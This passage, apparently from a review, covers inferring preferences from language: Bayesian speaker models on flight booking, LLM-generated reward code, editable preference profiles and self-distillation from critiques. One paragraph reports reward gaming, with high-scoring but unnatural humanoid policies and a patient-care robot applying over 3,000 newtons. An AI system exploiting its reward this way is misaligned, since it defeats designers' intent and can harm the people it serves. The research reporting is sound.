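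The probability that she wants a flight, p_opt, comes from the noisy-choice rule. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues made β infinite, so the model assumes that she always wants the flight with the highest reward. The probability that she would use these words, p_refer, comes from a network trained to follow instructions. A phrase is likely if it would lead that network to the intended flight rather than another one. This network has the same role as the literal listener in the cookie example, so an agent that infers preferences still needs to ground instructions.

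The p_reward term is the probability that a traveller with given weights would choose these words to describe her tastes. It doesn't depend on which flights are available.

The weight the model gives to getting today's flight right is α, which Lin and colleagues call the speaker's nearsightedness. Setting α to 1 assumes that she speaks only to identify a flight, so the assistant can learn about her tastes only from which flight she wanted. Fu and colleagues made this assumption when they inferred rewards from demonstrated routes and linked those rewards to commands. Setting α to 0 assumes that she is only describing her tastes and would say the same thing whatever flights were on the list. The best value depends on how many future decisions she expects the assistant to make for her.

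After each request, the updated belief about θ becomes the prior for the next one.

### A worked example

Suppose today's list has an expensive JetBlue flight and two cheap Delta flights. The assistant thinks its user is equally likely to be any of three people. Anna likes JetBlue. Ben likes expensive flights, perhaps because his employer pays and he collects points. Carla likes JetBlue and, less strongly, cheap flights. All three would choose the JetBlue flight, and the user says, "the JetBlue flight."

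For simplicity, assume that the user could only have said "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Both identify the same flight, so someone who only wanted that flight would be equally likely to use either. This makes p_action 0.5 for all three people. They differ in how likely they are to mention JetBlue when describing their tastes. Let this probability, p_reward, be 0.9 for Anna, 0.1 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla.

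With α = 0.5, the likelihood for Anna is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Ben and 0.55 for Carla. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.55, gives the assistant's new beliefs.

| User | p_action | p_reward | Likelihood at α = 0.5 | Belief at α = 1 | Belief at α = 0.5 | Belief at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
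| Ben | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The assistant learns nothing from the choice of flight alone, because all three people would have made it, but the choice of words makes Ben less likely. Suppose next week's list offers a cheap JetBlue flight and two expensive Delta flights, and the user is asleep. Anna and Carla would both want JetBlue, so the assistant is 81% confident that the user would want it too. At α = 1, its confidence would be 67%.

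If the user is awake and asks for "the JetBlue flight" again, the assistant learns more from the same words. Ben would have wanted one of the expensive Delta flights, so his p_action falls to 0 and his likelihood to 0.05. "The expensive flight" no longer identifies the JetBlue flight, so p_action rises to 1 for Anna and Carla, and their likelihoods rise to 0.95 and 0.80. The probability the assistant assigns to Ben drops from 19% to about 1%. With the first week's list, it would have dropped only to 10%. Ben remains possible because the p_reward term allows for the small chance that he would mention JetBlue anyway.

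This example also shows a weakness of the model, which treats the two requests as independent evidence about the user's tastes. Some people repeat a phrase out of habit, and for them the second "JetBlue" adds much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

### Testing the model on human requests

To test whether this works with real language, Lin and colleagues created a dataset called FLIGHTPREF by having pairs of online workers play a flight-booking game. One player, the traveller, received a weight for each of eight features, set at random to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1: four airlines, the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and how long before a meeting the flight arrived. In the first round, the traveller described the best of three flights to the other player, the assistant. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess which was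 best or ask for another description.

A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20. The travellers therefore had a reason to use words that would help the assistant in later rounds as well as the current one. Real customers who only want to book a flight may be less helpful.

The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing, so their results are for pairs who communicated unusually well. After each utterance, the model estimated the traveller's weights and used them to choose one flight from each of 1,000 randomly generated lists of three, with no further instructions. The researchers counted how often it picked the flight that was best under the traveller's true weights. Choosing at random would be right 33% of the time.

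| Evidence about the traveller | Accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|
| Only the flight she wanted (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only her words as a description of her tastes (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| The better of the two in each round, chosen by an oracle | 62.9% |

An agent that treats words as evidence about preferences clearly does better than one that uses them only to find the right flight. Combining both kinds of evidence improves on words alone by much less, 1.3 percentage points. This gain was statistically significant over all rounds together, but when the researchers grouped results by number of utterances, it was significant only for five or more. For comparison, a model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%. The full model still chose the wrong flight about two times in five, which would be far too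 often for an assistant that buys tickets without asking.

Words helped most in the early rounds. People tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, so one sentence can reveal the weights that decide most choices, whereas a single choice of flight is compatible with many different sets of weights. As the game went on, travellers kept mentioning the same features, but each new list forced them to make a different trade-off, so their choices continued to supply information about all eight features. Lin and colleagues suggest that choices could matter even more in complicated tasks, where people find it hard to put exact trade-offs into words.

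The two sources also suited different remarks. Reading the words as a description helped most with remarks such as "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" Using only the chosen flight did much better for "the cheaper the better". Although that remark also sounds like a description of the traveller's tastes, it covers only price, while the flight she wanted gave evidence about the other features.

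The oracle in the last row of the table was told which source would give the better answer in each round. A practical system would have to work this out from the remark itself or from information about the user. Lin and colleagues give the example "i like the cheap jetblue flight", which could mean that the user likes JetBlue in general or could just identify a flight.

Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the request, since the instruction-following network picked the right flight only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which it was wrong, the full model's lead over the words-only version after six utterances grew from two points to six. A booking site could avoid this problem by letting people click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

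The researchers also tested whether the speaker model was necessary. They replaced it with networks that predicted the weights directly from the words, without considering how likely a person with those weights would be to say those words. Accuracy was 53.6% with one version and 52.7% with another, compared with 59.1% for the full model. The replacement networks used only the words, so part of this gap may come from losing the evidence about which flight was chosen. But a words-only version that kept the speaker model scored 57.8%, which suggests that reasoning about the speaker accounts for most of the gap.

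FLIGHTPREF is a limited test of the wider position. The travellers described preferences that the researchers had assigned to them, and people reading weights from a screen may talk about their tastes more systematically than people who have never thought about how much a stop matters to them. The reward function was linear, and the model had the right list of features from the start. Every combination of weights was equally likely, whereas most real travellers prefer cheap flights, which an assistant could assume from the start. The language model was BERT, a small text encoder by later standards.

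### Learning from features that people don't mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used some of the same utterances to learn more from comparisons. Developers often train reward models by asking people which of two options they prefer, but the answer doesn't reveal why. Peng and colleagues also ask which features mattered, and assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice.

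Peng and colleagues use a person's stated reason for a choice to turn one answer into several comparisons. Suppose a traveller prefers an expensive JetBlue flight with one stop to a cheap nonstop Delta flight and says that she chose it for the airline. The program can swap the two prices, the numbers of stops, or both, and assume that she would still choose JetBlue, which gives it four comparisons instead of one. Peng and colleagues were fairly cautious, since they swapped only the values that appeared in the pair and did not assume that price never matters to her.

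One method used GPT-4 to convert FLIGHTPREF utterances into lists of relevant features, and people also compared the two options feature by feature. In a test on 20 of the reward functions, it learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than standard training. In a separate mushroom-picking task with simulated answers, the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered.

The flight result is surprising because the assumption must often have been false. If all five possible values were equally likely, a FLIGHTPREF traveller cared about 6.4 of the eight features on average, and few people would list six features in a short request. The method probably still worked because people mention their strongest preferences first, and those determine most comparisons.

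Giving these explanations did not seem to burden people much. In a study with 36 people, those who also described the important features in words did not report finding the task harder or more frustrating than those who only compared mushrooms. People who had to compare every feature separately, without describing what mattered, found it harder. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase in effort.

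### Can a language model do the inference itself?

Modern language models understand requests far better than BERT, which raises the question of whether they still need a separate program to reason about preferences. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested preference inference separately from language understanding. They simplified the flight task to four features and showed the model only which flight a simulated user chose, without comments. After each round, they tested its recommendations on 100 new lists.

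They compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. This program improved from 58% accuracy after one round to 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research's summary of the work, attributes these results to shortcuts that untrained models often fall back on, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

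Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. Gemma's accuracy then rose from 57% after one round to 76% after five. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose from 50% to 61%. Imitating the program may have worked better because the correct answer in the first round depends on information that no assistant could have yet, whereas the program's guess reflects what is reasonable to conclude so far. Gemma also improved on tasks outside the training data. Its final accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% before training to 66%, and its accuracy in an online shopping task rose from 54% to 73%.

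Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, investigated what this training had changed inside the model. The version trained on the Bayesian program agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

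The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the activity in the model's middle layers, and these estimates were more accurate in the Bayesian-trained version. When they copied that version's internal estimates into the other version, the other version's recommendations matched the program's more often, though still less often than the Bayesian-trained version's did. So the model's recommendations depended at least partly on its estimates of the user's preferences.

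These experiments show that a language model can learn to infer preferences from choices. They don't test Lin and colleagues' claim about words, because the simulated users never explained or described anything. To teach a model to learn from conversation in the same way, developers would need a Bayesian program that also includes a speaker model, and the language model would probably copy any mistakes in it. Qiu and colleagues also tested models that are now old, and they didn't settle whether models trained to reason in words would need this teaching.

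In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 real people to state their preferences and then choose from five lists of flights. Every method did worse than it had with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the first round, since many people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve with more choices to learn from. The fine-tuned models did improve, and outperformed the exact Bayesian program. That program assumed users always choose the best flight for them, so a single careless choice could lead it to rule out the correct preferences.

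In another variation, the researchers asked the language model to rate the traveller's preferences, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" A separate program then used these ratings to choose a flight. This generally worked better than asking the language model to recommend a flight directly. The traveller could also read and correct the ratings before the assistant books anything.

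## The case for writing the goal down as code or text

An assistant that rates a traveller's interest in price from 1 to 5 has put one of her preferences in a form she can check. Some researchers want to do this with the whole goal, by having a language model turn what the person says into a program or written description for the agent to work towards. People can read, test and edit the result, which they can't do with the numbers inside a trained policy or with weights on unnamed features.

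### From a request to a reward function

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to turn a request such as "push the chair to the marked position" into code that calculates a reward at every time step. GPT-4 also receives an expert's Python description of the simulated environment, which lists the quantities the code can use, such as the positions of the robot and the chair. The code usually gives partial credit for progress, such as getting closer to the chair, because a robot rewarded only for finishing may never receive a reward.

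The software runs the new function and sends any error messages back to GPT-4. This cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. Training took between half an hour and ten hours per task. The user watches a video of the trained robot and comments on it, GPT-4 revises the function, and training starts again.

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written rewards, or better. User comments also clarified ambiguous requests. A simulated four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up. After a user commented that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", the next policy got it right. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%, but only when GPT-4's first attempt was fairly good.

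*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated most of the user's part. GPT-4 reads the environment's source code and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and picks the best function using a fitness function, a measure of success that the task's designers supply. It then asks GPT-4 for 16 improved versions, for five rounds in total.

GPT-4 also receives a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. If one part stayed the same, the policy was not learning to improve it, so GPT-4 may rescale or rewrite that part. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without these summaries, average performance fell by 28.6%. With the summaries, Eureka's rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks.

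In one task, two robot hands had to bring a kettle to a bucket. The expert's reward penalized each hand's distance from its handle and added a bonus for bringing the spout close to the bucket. Policies trained on it succeeded 11% of the time. GPT-4 kept the same three terms but rescaled the distances and weighted the terms by 5, 3 and 2, and success rose to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them.

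### The numbers that a sentence leaves out

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot, "Be quick but keep away from the vase." A language model might translate this as

reward = speed − k × max(0, 0.5 − distance),

where speed is in metres per second and distance is how close the robot comes to the vase, in metres. The penalty is zero if the robot stays at least half a metre away. Closer than that, it grows with every centimetre, and k sets how fast.

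| Path | Speed | Distance | Reward at k = 5 | Reward at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the vase | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Around the vase | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At k = 5 the robot goes around the vase, and at k = 1 it goes close to it. The two paths tie at k = 2. The sentence doesn't show whether the speaker's k is above or below 2, so the language model has to guess that and the half-metre limit. If the limit were 0.3 metres, the robot would take the faster path whatever the value of k.

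The formula makes these guesses visible, but few people could tell whether "k = 5" is right. It would be easier to show the speaker both paths and ask which she prefers. If she chooses the path around the vase, k must be above 2.

But that answer may not be enough in a new environment. Suppose the fast path in another room passes 0.4 metres from the vase at the same speed, while the slow path is unchanged. The fast path now scores 0.9 at k = 3 and 0.7 at k = 5, compared with 0.8 for the slow path. The robot therefore takes the fast path at k = 3 and the slow path at k = 5, even though both values sent it around the vase in the first room.

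Real reward code has the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic's fellows programme, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, found that extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Automated search can find good weights if it has a measure of success, but for the vase the only such measure is what the speaker wants.

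### What newer methods improved

Testing a reward function is slow because it means training a policy. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) puts the time at hours for one candidate and hundreds of hours for a full search. CARD, a method from 2025, reduces this time by checking new reward functions against recordings of earlier attempts. If a function scores failed attempts above successful ones, CARD rejects it before any training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) instead splits a long task into short subtasks, because reward functions for whole tasks tend to become very complex.

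Li and colleagues found that earlier methods also leave many of their search results unused. In one kind of search, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their own system lets a language model search every past program, training curve and error message and keep notes on what went wrong. With the same number of training runs, its average success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average for earlier methods. On a power-grid task, its score was 192.8% higher than their average. Its lead over the best earlier method would be smaller.

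The benchmark study found less support for elaborate methods. It compared six published systems with equal training budgets. REvolve did best on most of the tasks, but none of the other five was consistently better than the rest. The study also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. These were mostly simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model and keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training.

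They then added five design choices to an existing method, and the resulting system, ERA-U, ranked above every earlier method except REvolve. ERA-U uses a vision-language model instead of a fitness function to rate the robot's performance from images. This is closer to what an ordinary user would need, since someone who asks a robot for something new rarely has a program that measures success.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. In tests with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the two people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. Both raters co-wrote the study, so their opinions are limited evidence. Two other results don't depend on those opinions. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons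 of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers also wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained ones.

### Preference profiles in words

Reward code works best when a simulator supplies quantities such as speed and distance, but someone's taste in films or emails is easier to describe in words. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used such descriptions in writing assistants. When a user edits a draft, a language model infers the user's preferences from the changes, describes them in text, and uses the description when it drafts something similar.

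A user could read such a profile and correct it. But the effect of the correction would depend on how the language model interpreted the new wording, and the model might also apply the profile where it doesn't fit. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by linking each statement in the profile to a number in a preference model.

The method starts with a set of options, such as 100 films. A text encoder represents each film as 4,096 numbers, which help predict people's choices, but a reader can't interpret them. A language model looks at 100 pairs of films and writes five reasons for choosing each film. It then groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as humour, action and emotional depth. For each dimension, it judges which film in a pair has more of that quality. A program uses these judgements to find the weighted combination of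 the 4,096 numbers that best matches that dimension.

The model can now describe a person's taste with ten named weights, θ. It uses the noisy-choice rule to predict which of two films that person will pick.

After each choice, the screen shows what the model would infer about three dimensions on which the films differ strongly. If someone picks an action comedy over a quiet drama, the screen might display a statement that she loves action, when she chose the film for its jokes. In one version of the experiment, she can only keep or remove the statement. In the other, she can change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

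The program turns each answer into a number, with zero for a statement she removes, and averages the numbers for each dimension. It rescales these averages to give a second set of weights, θ̄, that reflects her edits. It then chooses the θ that minimises

choice error + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖².

The choice error is large when θ makes her actual choices unlikely. The λ term discourages extreme weights, and the μ term pulls θ towards her edits, more strongly when μ is larger. The program therefore treats her edits as evidence, which her choices can partly outweigh. If she says she is indifferent to action but keeps choosing action films, her weight on action may stay positive.

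The researchers tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of each group gave no feedback, which let the researchers test the ten dimensions alone. The named dimensions predicted choices held out of training more accurately than ten random directions in the encoder's numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least about as well as ten dimensions from principal components analysis, a standard statistical method whose dimensions have no readable names, so making the model readable didn't reduce accuracy in that comparison.

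Everyone else edited the model's conclusions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the edits added over the same model without them. The "tuned" column uses values of μ and λ that the researchers chose afterwards with data from other participants. The "live" column uses the values from the experiment itself. The last column gives participants' average preference between the two profiles on a six-point scale, where positive numbers favour the profile that used their edits.

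| Task and type of edit | Gain, tuned | Gain, live | Preference for edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

With tuned settings, the edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases. They helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little other information. With the live settings, only the gain for keeping or removing statements about dilemmas was statistically significant. Yet participants, who saw profiles produced with the live settings, preferred the edited version in all four cases. Their preference was strongest for films, where the edits had almost no effect on accuracy.

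People may like a profile partly because it repeats what they have just said. That may not be the only reason, since they also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate in all four cases, but each person judged only one prediction from each model. A user's approval of a written profile is weak evidence that it will predict what she chooses next.

### Does readable mean correctable?

To correct a written objective, a person has to notice the error and then make a change that has the intended effect. Text2Reward's success provides little evidence about whether people can find errors by reading code, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, working from videos and learning curves without seeing the program. They did find an error when they later inspected the code, though they knew how to read it and already had a reason to suspect it. One reward for opening a door had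 no term for how far the door had moved, which explained why the robot was learning poorly.

Ma and colleagues published a full exchange in which a person taught a simulated humanoid to run. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment from the person, GPT-4 revised the reward, and the robot ran crouched like a duck. The next revision added a penalty for a low torso, and the robot began hopping on one foot. GPT-4 wrote a new version to stop the hopping but left out the torso penalty. When the person noticed and asked for the penalty back, GPT-4 restored it.

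That person caught a missing line, but the same program had at least two other faults that the exchange never mentions and that someone reading only the labels would miss. One line is labelled "Reward for alternating leg movements", but its formula takes the difference between two joint readings at a single moment, so a robot that holds its joints in one uneven position can score as well as one that alternates its legs. Another line, meant to penalise jumping, counts the feet off the ground across all the robots training in parallel and subtracts that total from every robot's reward, so the penalty barely depends on what any one robot does.

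The robot still learned to run. A large majority of 20 people preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it was slightly slower than the one from Eureka's best automatic reward. The comments improved the robot's behaviour, but each change could also have unintended effects, as the sequence of squat jumps, duck walk and hopping shows. People discovered these effects only after training another policy.

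Automatic checks catch some errors earlier. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs unit tests on each generated function to check that it executes and returns output of the right shape and type. Both faulty lines in the running example would pass such tests. A better check for the vase would score the two paths before training and see whether the function ranks them as the speaker would. Code has an advantage over a description in words here, because anyone with a few example paths can test what the formula rewards without understanding it.

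People watching a robot can also miss problems that they might find by reading its reward function. In the benchmark study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for patient-care tasks, where success depends on things like contact force that are hard to see on video. A reader could discover that the reward function has no limit on force, but only if she thought to look for one.

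Some errors can't be fixed by editing the model's existing statements about a user's preferences. The ten film dimensions in From Weights to Words captured about 15% of the variation between films. The encoder received each film's director and leading actors, but none of the ten dimensions is about either. Someone who watches anything with a favourite actor could correct the model's statements about action and humour, but could not add the preference that explains her choices.

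To test correctability directly, researchers could give ordinary users an objective with a known mistake, such as a wrong weight or a missing feature, and ask them to find and fix it. The researchers would then train or run the agent on the edited objective and check its behaviour in an environment the users had not seen.

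## The case for training directly on critiques

People who couldn't find the faulty line in a reward function can often say what is wrong with the result. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a reader who says that a summary "is mostly accurate, but it overlooks the main character's motivation." This tells the model where the fault is and how to fix it. If developers reduce the remark to a score of six out of ten, the model has to find out by trial and error what was missing.

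Advocates of training on critiques want the model to learn directly from what a critique says. They also hope to avoid needing a separate model of people's preferences, since a language model can already read a complaint and act on it. The hard part is making the improvement last, so that the model's first attempt at a new summary is as good as one it has revised after a critique.

### Learning from revisions

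Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced a method called imitation learning from language feedback and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A language model drafts a summary, and a hired annotator describes its most important shortcoming. A language model then writes five revisions, using the post, the draft and the critique. To select one, the program asks a language model whether each revision incorporates the feedback, and keeps the revision with the highest probability of "yes". Finally, the developers fine-tune a model to

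maximise Σ log π(x* | c),

where c is the post and x* is the selected revision. The formula leaves out the draft and the critique, so the model learns to write the improved summary from the post alone.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on 5,000 examples and asked people to compare its summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Comparisons won against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
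| Fine-tuned on the drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuned on revisions, plus a reward model | 50.8% |

The figures for the fine-tuned models have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the small lead of revisions over human-written summaries could be chance, although revisions also came out ahead with fewer training examples. The last row comes from a separate evaluation, in which the model wrote 64 summaries of each post and a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons between pairs of summaries picked the best. The large effect of this selection counts against the hope that critiques make a preference model unnecessary. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the drafting model, which had learned from no critiques, also beat every fine-tuned model used without the reward model.

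Some of the improvement in the revisions had little to do with the critiques. People preferred the selected revision to the draft 69% of the time, but they also preferred a revision written without the critique to the draft 59% of the time. The critiques did help, since the selected revisions fixed the main problem in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when the model hadn't read the critique. Model size also mattered. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%.

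### A model that teaches itself

Imitation learning from language feedback uses a critique to produce a new text for the model to copy, while self-distillation uses the critique to grade the original answer word by word. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to each possible next word. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher has the critique in its prompt.

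*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's code includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The training program adds this feedback to the prompt and recalculates the model's probability of writing each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer. Most of the probabilities barely change, but they fall where the code extends the range to n. Training therefore discourages the mistake and has little effect on the rest of the answer.

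The signal for each token is

A = log π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | question, earlier tokens).

Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The signal is log 0.1 − log 0.8, or about −2.1, so training makes the token less likely. A token with the same probability both times gets a signal of zero. To cover every token the model might have written, the researchers minimise

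Σ KL(student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities),

where the sum runs over positions in the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. The program holds the teacher fixed during each update. Otherwise, the teacher could drift towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback.

The paper compares this method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In GRPO, the model attempts a question several times, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit, which is that attempt's reward minus the average reward across all the attempts. If every attempt fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing, even if each failure produced a helpful error message.

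On 131 programming-contest problems, self-distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. But the model trained on these same problems with half of the tests and was then scored on the full set, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems. The science and tool-use evaluations used separate test questions, and on those self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

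Criticism accounts for only part of these gains. The science and tool-use tasks returned only a score, so the teacher saw a successful attempt at the same question in place of criticism of the failed one. In the programming task, the teacher could see both error messages and any successful attempt. In a shorter training run, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both.

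The method also depends on how well the model interprets feedback. Self-distillation only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

### Critiques during training but not afterwards

Programs can return error messages whenever they run, but a person won't be there to criticise every answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a model critiques during training and tested its first attempts without them. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques.

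In their version of self-distillation, the learner writes a second answer after reading the critique. Training then adjusts how likely the learner is to give that second answer to the original question, in proportion to

A = reward of the second answer − average reward of the first answers.

Suppose two of eight first answers are right and all eight second answers are right. The average first reward is 0.25, so each second answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the researchers subtracted the average reward of the second answers instead, as in GRPO, every weight would be zero, and the learner would gain nothing even though the critiques had worked perfectly.

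Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique itself. It combines ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra loss,

−log π(critique | question, answer),

which is small when the learner expects what the critic wrote. A score for a failed answer is the same whatever went wrong, but a critique gives the learner many words to predict about the particular mistake.

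The table shows performance on first attempts. Scores are percentages except for story writing, which a language model judged on a scale from 1 to 10. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, second attempt after critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
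| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition maths | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Simply including critiques in the conversation during training usually did little to improve first attempts, except on the binary matrix puzzle. Self-distillation and feedback modelling helped far more on the logic and path puzzles than on competition maths.

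To check whether the words mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that indicated only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks they tried, which supports the view that reducing a critique to a score wastes information. However, the critic was about thirty times the learner's size, so it may also have passed on knowledge that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Both methods still needed a reward for each answer, so the critiques only supplemented a score.

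### Why seeing the feedback may not be enough

Self-distillation assumes that the model does better once it has the feedback. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often isn't true of agents on multi-step tasks. They trained a small Qwen3 model on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The feedback was whatever the shop's software returned after each action, with no reward or human criticism.

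The untrained model solved 27.2% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of four tries succeeded. Self-distillation raised this to only 29.4%, because the teacher itself solved only 30.1%, even with the feedback in its prompt. Also training the model to predict what the software would return raised the teacher's success rate to 46.7% and the student's to 38.7%. GRPO reached 33.3%, although it had access to the true rewards. Training the model to predict the software's responses without self-distillation lowered its success rate from 27.2% to 20.1%.

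Their explanation is that a model must learn how its actions affect the environment before it can make good use of the results. But a better teacher didn't always produce a better student. When Guo and colleagues gave the prediction task less weight, the teacher improved to 49.1% while the student dropped to 36.5%. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where a model that solves problems well with extra information can be a bad teacher for a student without that information.

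*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a 2026 review of self-distillation, calls one cause leakage, where the student learns shortcuts that rely on information it won't have later. The review also reports that when a strong model taught a weaker one, the student scored 63.0 if the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 if the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 if it had step-by-step hints. This result favours critiques that explain a particular step over revealing the answer.

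Raw feedback may not identify that step. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) points out that an error message can show that a request to another program failed without showing which earlier decision caused the failure. In its method, a model reviews the whole attempt and writes a diagnosis for each step. The teacher then reads only the diagnosis, so in effect the system writes its own critique before training on it.

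### How much information a critique can add

Xu and colleagues analyze mathematically when an agent can learn from words alone. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives feedback in words and earns a reward that it never sees. It tries to keep its regret low, the total difference between the best possible rewards and the rewards it earned.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward for every action. In film recommendation, a hypothesis could describe the viewer's tastes. A verifier compares each hypothesis with the feedback and returns 0 if they're consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. The verifier can rule out a hypothesis, but one that is consistent with the feedback may still be false.

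Suppose an assistant considers three hypotheses about a viewer: she cares only about whether a film is fantasy, only about whether it is recent, or about both. The assistant recommends an old fantasy film. A thumbs-down would rule out only the hypothesis that she cares only about fantasy. If she instead says, "I love fantasy, but the effects looked dated," that also rules out the hypothesis that she cares only about recency.

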